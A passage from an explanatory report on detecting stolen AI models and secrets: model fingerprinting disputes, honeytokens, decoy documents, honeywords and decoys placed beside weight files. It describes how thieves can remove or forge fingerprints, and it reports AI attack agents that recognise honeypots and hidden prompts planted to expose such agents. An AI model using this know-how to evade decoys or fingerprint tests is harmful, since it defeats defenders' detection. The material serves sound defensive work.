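Planted marks help only if the developer added them before the theft. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the other methods.

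### Three disputes over open models

In May 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, and said they had trained it for less than $500. Users soon noticed that its code and configuration closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. Llama3-V's developers replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer.

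The MiniCPM team then tested Llama3-V on ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips, using data it had scanned and labelled itself and had not published. Llama3-V could read many of the characters, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. In early June, the two students apologised and withdrew the model, saying that the third developer had written the code. The bamboo-slip data worked much like KinGuard's invented families, though nobody had planted it for that purpose.

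In the second dispute, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei in July 2025 of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied within each layer of both models, and found that the two layer-by-layer patterns had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's AI laboratory denied building Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

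Interpreting a correlation of 0.927 requires knowing how often unrelated models score that high. In a later comparison by Yang and colleagues, the group's method gave the right answer 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. If the method detected 90% of copies and wrongly flagged 10% of unrelated models, a match would raise a 3% probability of copying only to 22%. Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so other researchers could examine them with better methods.

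In March 2026, a user noticed that Cursor's service identified its Composer 2 model by an internal name containing "kimi". Cursor then acknowledged using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but said that about three-quarters of the computing power had gone into its own training. The use was authorised, but one of Cursor's founders called it a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi at the launch.

The first clue in the Llama3-V and Composer cases came from carelessness, and someone hiding a stolen model would probably be more careful. The original models in all three disputes were openly available, so outsiders could make the comparisons. If someone stole a closed model, only its developer could run most of these tests, and others would have to trust the result or appoint a neutral examiner.

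### Removing and forging fingerprints

A thief who knows how a test works can try to train the fingerprint away, but this may also damage the model. When SELF tested this on Llama 2, the distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become much worse at language.

Tests that depend on particular texts are easier to evade if the thief knows them. Tang and colleagues simulated a thief who knew everything about TrFP except the developer's test texts. The thief could remove the similarity on his own texts, but it stayed above the threshold on the developer's secret ones. The developer should therefore keep its test texts private and replace any that it has revealed. These experiments used small models and only 1,000 training steps, so a well-funded laboratory might be able to hide the similarity better.

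A dishonest developer could also forge a match to accuse an innocent rival. SELF demonstrated this against HuRef, an older method that depends on the input text. Searching for inputs that made two unrelated models look alike raised their similarity from 28% to 95% after 100 rounds, without changing either model. The choice of ordinary dataset can also skew the result. With REEF, the similarity between Llama 2 and an unrelated Mistral model was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.68 on another.

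The accuser therefore shouldn't choose the inputs after seeing the suspect model. A neutral examiner could choose them, or both sides could agree on them beforehand. For a planted mark, the developer can publish a hash of the texts before releasing its model. If the developer later reveals texts with the same hash, anyone can check that it didn't pick them to fit the suspect.

### Models that nobody can test

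All these tests need something from the suspect, even if only text, so they can't detect a thief who runs the model privately and publishes nothing. A company could also use a stolen model internally, for example to write code, and sell a different model to the public. A test of the public model would then correctly find no match. The fall from 3% to 0.3% in the illustration applies only to the model the developer tested, not to everything the rival may be running.

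A thief who publishes text from a stolen private model takes a small risk of being detected. Kuditipudi and colleagues can sometimes recognise a model from a few hundred tokens of its writing, without access to the suspect's copy. The developer repeats the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether its original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. For a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, repeating the last 1% ten times would cost about $7.8 million. Few developers would spend that much unless they already had a particular text and suspect in mind.

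## Decoy secrets that report their own use

A honeytoken, which many companies call a canary token, is a fake secret with no legitimate use. Its owner places it among real secrets and watches for anyone using it. Because the thief triggers the alert, the developer doesn't need a suspect first, as it would for a fingerprint test. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens automatically, credits the researcher Lance Spitzner with defining the idea. He listed four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

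A thief often sets off the developer's planted honeytoken outside the developer's systems, for example by trying a stolen key on Amazon's servers from a laptop at home. The alert can therefore reveal a theft that the developer's logs missed.

### One fake key, from planting to alert

To make a fake cloud key, an engineer creates a user in the company's Amazon account, gives that user no permissions and generates an access key for it, roughly as Trend Micro recommends. Amazon accepts the key, but the key doesn't give access to anything. The engineer puts it in one project's store of passwords, under an ordinary name, and records its location.

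An intruder can copy that store without triggering an alarm, because copying text doesn't involve Amazon. The alarm comes when the intruder tests the stolen keys, often with a program that tries them all. The program sends Amazon a request to identify the account each key belongs to, which works even if the key has no permissions. Amazon records the request in a log called CloudTrail. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* describes software that watches this log and alerts the company when the request appears.

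The alert gives the time of the request and the internet address it came from. If every store has its own fake key, the alert also shows which store the intruder copied. It doesn't identify the intruder, since the address may belong to a service that hides its customers' locations. It also doesn't show what else the intruder took, or when.

A developer can narrow down the date of a theft by replacing the decoys regularly. If it replaces the fake key in its secret store on the first of each month, and the March key sets off an alarm in August, someone copied the store in March. Investigators then know which month's logs to search, if they still have them. This works only where the store doesn't keep old versions. A Git repository does keep them, so a thief who copied one in August would get the March key too.

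### The 2025 attack on Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs, the monitoring software company that refused to pay extortionists in May 2026, had caught an earlier intruder with a fake key. Its *Canary tokens* (2025) describes planting fake Amazon keys among the secrets the company stored on GitHub. Some keys covered the whole organisation and others a single repository.

On 26 April 2025, an attacker exploited a badly configured GitHub Action, an automated job that runs when somebody proposes a change to a project. This let the attacker's code run in a trusted environment, where it could read passwords and keys. The attacker then checked the stolen keys with TruffleHog, a free program that finds credentials and tests whether they work. One of the keys was a decoy, and testing it triggered a Slack alert to the security team.

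The company says the alert showed where the intruder got in and that staff contained the intrusion within minutes. The alert came on the same day as the theft, while the median for outside warnings in Mandiant's 2025 data was 26 days. The company believes it would have detected the attack later without the decoys, which is plausible, though nobody can check how much later.

Grafana Labs took another 16 days to find out what the attacker had done, which a single alert from a fake key could not have shown. Its *Grafana security update* (2025) describes how the company searched its logs for code changes, login attempts and access to stored credentials. It concluded that the attack had exposed some credentials and a repository of tools, but no customer data. It also found that the attacker had tried to delete the traces and that secrets in five public repositories were affected.

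The decoy worked partly because Grafana Labs had switched to a paid type of canary token that TruffleHog didn't recognise. TruffleHog recognises some free canary tokens without contacting Amazon, so those would not have sent an alert.

### When the thief already has a working key

A year later, the same company learned of a theft from an extortion demand. On 11 May 2026, a poisoned software package leaked some of its credentials, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company replaced the credentials it knew were affected but missed one. Starting at 13:28 on 14 May, someone used that credential to copy all the company's repositories, including private ones with internal tools and business information.

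The extortionist published a demand on the evening of 15 May, and the security team learned of it at 8:30 the next morning, 43 hours after the copying began. The company had planted tens of thousands of decoys by August 2025, but its detailed timeline mentions no alert from any of them, probably because the thief already had a credential that opened everything and didn't need to try others.

Decoys therefore work best against intruders who are still exploring, and less well against a thief, possibly an employee, who already has the right key and knows which files to take.

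### Stoll's fake files

Computer decoys go back at least to the 1980s. In a 1988 article, Clifford Stoll, who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, described tracking an intruder through the laboratory's network. Technicians traced the connections to a German city, but the intruder never stayed connected long enough for them to identify the telephone.

Stoll's team invented a set of memos about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. They made the files readable only by their owner and the system manager, and attached alarms. The intruder found the memos and spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace.

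The memos also listed a fictitious secretary from whom readers could request further documents by post. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the secretary asking to join the mailing list. Only someone who had seen or heard about the stolen files could have known the secretary's name. The letter showed that the information had travelled from Germany to an American contact, which the laboratory's computer records could not have shown. Investigators later found that the hacker had been selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

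### Decoy documents

In 2009 Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, tried to define what makes a good decoy. They imagined giving an attacker one real document and one decoy and asking which is real. A perfect decoy is one for which the attacker can do no better than guess:

probability that the attacker picks the real document = 1/2

But they also argued that a decoy needn't be perfect if opening it sets off an alarm. An intruder who opens a file called "stolen passwords" and realises it is fake has already triggered the alarm.

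To test this, they put decoy files on computers at their university and posted the login details on internet forums, as if by accident. The machines had 20 visitors in the first week. Almost all of them looked at the decoys among their first few files, so an alarm on reading would have caught nearly everyone. Only five, or a quarter, set off an alarm by using a fake password or changing one. With so few visitors, the true share for use could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Some of the visitors were probably just curious and would never have tried someone else's password.

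The researchers also hid beacons in documents. A beacon makes the program that opens a document contact a server, for example to fetch an invisible picture. The PDF beacons worked in all 11 tests with Adobe's reader but failed in both tests with other readers. The Word beacons failed in Google Docs and OpenOffice. Neither kind would contact the server if a thief opened the document offline.

Beacons would probably have failed against Linwei Ding, who pasted text from Google's documents into a notes app, because copying text can leave behind the invisible picture that acts as the beacon. Ding would have copied a fake password or web address along with the rest of the text, but it would have raised an alarm only if somebody had tried it.

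### Honeywords

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the same idea to stolen password files. A well-run website stores its users' passwords only as hashes, which are hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, and the website can't detect this because it happens on the thief's own computers.

Under their scheme, the website stores hashes of several passwords for each user, of which only one is real. The others are honeywords. A separate server, the honeychecker, knows which is the real one. The thief may crack the whole list for a user, but then has to choose one to log in with. If he picks a honeyword, the honeychecker raises the alarm. With k passwords per user that all look equally likely, the chance of an alarm on the first login is

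1 − 1/k

With 20 passwords, that is 95%. If the thief tries m accounts, the chance rises to 1 − (1/k)^m, or 99.75% for two accounts.

The formula depends on the honeywords looking like real passwords. In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (2018), Wang and colleagues found that an attacker could pick the real password on the first guess about 30% of the time, instead of the expected 5%, because people choose some passwords more often than others. An attacker who knew personal details about the user succeeded more than half the time. At a 30% success rate, the chance of an alarm is 70% for one account and 91% for two. Honeywords are still useful at that rate, but a thief who needs only one administrator's account has a fair chance of getting in without triggering an alarm.

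### The chance of an alarm

A similar calculation works for a pile of stolen keys. If d of the N stolen secrets are decoys and the thief tries k of them at random, the chance of an alarm is

1 − C(N − d, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that happen to avoid every decoy. For 100 stolen secrets:

| Secrets the thief tries | 1 decoy | 5 decoys | 10 decoys |
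|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A program such as TruffleHog tries every key it finds, so even one decoy that it doesn't recognise as a decoy is enough to trigger an alarm. A patient thief who tries only one key has a 95% chance of avoiding five decoys, and a thief who tries none won't trigger an alarm at all.

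Real thieves try the most promising keys first, rather than at random as the formula assumes. A decoy that appears to open the production systems is therefore worth more than several that appear to open an old test server. The formula also assumes that the decoys are among the stolen secrets. If a company puts decoys in half its projects and a thief copies one project at random, every percentage in the table falls by half.

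### How well attackers recognise decoys

A thief who can recognise the decoys will skip them, but recognising one only after trying it is no use, because the attempt has already alerted the defender. *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022), by Thinkst, a company that makes decoys, explains that a decoy fails if attackers can test whether it is fake without triggering an alert. Grafana Labs' free tokens would have failed in this way.

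Much of the recent research concerns AI agents that break into systems by themselves. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an agent called Rouxii, which correctly identified honeypots (whole fake computers) in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues to look for, and in 19% without the clues. These were widely available open-source honeypots, whose code anyone can study, so a custom-made decoy should be harder to spot.

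If an agent used the clues to recognise fake keys equally well and skipped them, the chance of an alarm in the example with 100 secrets, five decoys and ten tries would fall from about 35% to less than 2%.

However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised. This may not last, because attackers can build agents that skip anything suspicious, and some researchers have already built them.

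Defenders have also tried hiding instructions in decoys to make any AI agent that reads them reveal that it is an AI. Even if this works, the company doesn't learn who is operating the agent. Developers increasingly train their models to resist such instructions.

It is less clear how much decoys add to an already well-protected system. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies of AI attackers compare a system with decoys against an equally secure one without them. Without that comparison, researchers can count alarms but can't tell whether the decoys also slowed the attackers down or kept them away from the real secrets.

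### Two million fake secrets in AI prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), an article for the security company Dragos, describes the largest published experiment of this kind in the AI industry. Moore reports sending two million prompts containing decoys to suppliers of AI services, which exposed breaches at three of them.

Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that the team put each secret into one prompt to one provider between July and November 2026 and never used it again. The secrets included Amazon keys for an empty account, passwords for remote login, unique web addresses and references to private code. Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use them, so when someone tried a secret, he could trace the leak to the provider that had received it.

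Faisal reports that the providers had not known about the breaches, so Moore's decoys served as an outside warning. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many AI providers, later removed three of the providers.

An AI developer could use the same method to watch its own suppliers by putting a different fake key in the files it gives to each data company, cloud provider and contractor. The key should fit naturally into the material, like a password left in a code sample. If somebody tries the key, the developer knows whose copy leaked, perhaps before the supplier does. The intruder who used a supplier's credentials at Uber looked like the supplier, but an attempt to log in with a fake key would stand out because the supplier has no reason to use it.

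If no one uses a decoy secret, that is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. Moore's method could detect only thieves who tried the secrets, and a thief who wanted the prompts for training data might never do that.

### What works for model weights

A file of weights consists of numbers, so it can't send a signal by itself. Some older file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, and a developer could hide a beacon there. But a thief who works offline would block the signal, and converting the file to a format that holds only data would remove the beacon. Developers therefore have to put the alarm on something near the weights.

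A developer can store a fake weight file alongside the real one and raise an alarm whenever anyone reads it. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a free tool that creates decoy resources in an Amazon account and sends an alert when an intruder interacts with them. A developer could create a decoy storage area named after its next model. Storing two terabytes of random numbers there would cost about $46 a month, at a typical price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. The numbers needn't look like trained weights, because a thief would have to read the file to check them, and that would set off the alarm.

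The alarm might even come in time to save the real weights. If a thief finds four decoys and one real model that look alike and copies them one at a time, there is an 80% chance that the first is a decoy. Copying two terabytes at a gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so even if the thief starts with the real model, staff may notice the transfer and stop it before it finishes.

But the thief may know which file is real. An employee who works on the model does, and an intruder can watch which file the servers load. A decoy inside the real model's folder is harder to avoid. Developers usually split a large model into many files listed in an index. A developer could add one unlisted file, which its servers would never open but a thief copying the whole folder would. Backup software would also read the file, so the developer would have to leave it out of backups or exempt the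 backup account from the alarm. If the account is exempt, a thief who takes it over can copy everything without setting off the alarm.

A decoy weight file also depends on the storage system's logs, so strictly speaking it is part of the developer's internal monitoring. It gives no warning if a thief removes a disk or copies the weights from a server's memory.

A fake key in the same folder can still alert the developer after the thief has left. In October 2026, Tracebit introduced a product that creates decoy files containing fake credentials for this sort of use. A configuration file next to the weights might include a password for a supposed archive of training data. If the thief tries the password months later, from any computer with an internet connection, the developer gets an alert. But someone who wants only the weights has little reason to try it. An alert would also show only that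 someone had copied a file of a few hundred bytes. To find out whether they had also copied the terabytes of weights beside it, the developer would have to check its records of outgoing traffic.

False facts are better suited to training methods and other secrets that people can read or remember. As Stoll did with his nonexistent secretary, a developer could mention an invented project or a fictitious colleague's email address in a confidential document. If a message arrives at that address, or the project's name appears in a competitor's job advertisement, an outsider has probably seen the document. This kind of decoy still works when someone photographs the document or copies it by hand, which most software can't detect.

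The false fact should be very unlikely to come up by chance. A competitor might use the same common training setting, but is unlikely to pick the same name made of eight random letters, since there are about 209 billion such names. The false fact should also be harmless, because the developer's own staff read these documents. If one of them believes a false training setting and uses it in a large run, the decoy could do more damage than the theft it was meant to detect.

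| Decoy | What raises the alarm | Can it work after the copy has left? | Who is likely to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake weight file | Someone reads it in storage | No | An insider who knows the real file |
| Fake key beside the weights | Someone tries to log in with it | Yes, if the thief tries it online | A thief who wants only the weights |
| Beacon in a document | Someone opens it in a suitable program | Yes, if the computer is online | Anyone who copies only the text |
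| False fact in a document | Someone repeats it where the developer notices | Yes, even if the thief works offline | A thief who keeps the material private |

### False alarms and upkeep

Curious or careless employees sometimes use decoys, although in principle nobody has a legitimate reason to. Several people at Grafana Labs set off decoy credentials while looking around before the company had officially announced them. The security team asked them why, then closed the alerts as harmless. The company also advises against putting many decoys in public code, where strangers' automated scanners find and test them.

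Even rare false alarms add up when a company has many decoys. If it has 20,000, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a given year, it will get about 20 false alarms a year. If a real intruder sets one off every two years, about one alarm in 41 is real. Twenty or so alarms a year is still a manageable number to investigate, particularly if most can be resolved by asking a colleague one question.

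Combining decoys with software that learns each employee's habits can catch more impostors, but it produces far more false alarms. Allure Security Technology, a company that licensed decoy patents from Columbia University, reported a 95% chance of detecting a malicious session within 15 minutes, with one false alarm per 40-hour week. If that rate applies to each person, a developer with 1,000 employees would get about 1,000 false alarms a week.

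Telling employees about the decoys makes them less likely to trigger one by accident, but it also warns dishonest employees. Grafana Labs suggests keeping the decoys secret if the aim is to catch insiders, and accepting more false alarms. A developer could compromise by announcing that decoys exist without saying where they are. This might deter some thieves, though those who go ahead will be more careful about which keys they try.

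Planting a decoy takes minutes, but maintaining thousands of them takes continuing work. Each decoy needs an accurate record of its location, or the alert won't show which store the thief copied, and someone has to replace the decoy after an alarm. One Amazon account can hold at most 10,000 permanent decoy keys, because it is limited to 5,000 users with two keys each. Temporary keys have no such limit, but according to Tracebit they last at most 36 hours. Keeping one in place all year therefore takes about 244 replacements, which only software can do reliably.

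Someone must also be available to respond to the alerts. Grafana Labs received its 2025 alert on a weekend and could respond quickly because it had engineers in many time zones. The company recommends triggering a few decoys after installing them to check that the alerts arrive and that staff know what to do. If the alerting system has failed or an intruder has disabled it, staff will see no alerts, just as they would if nothing had been stolen.
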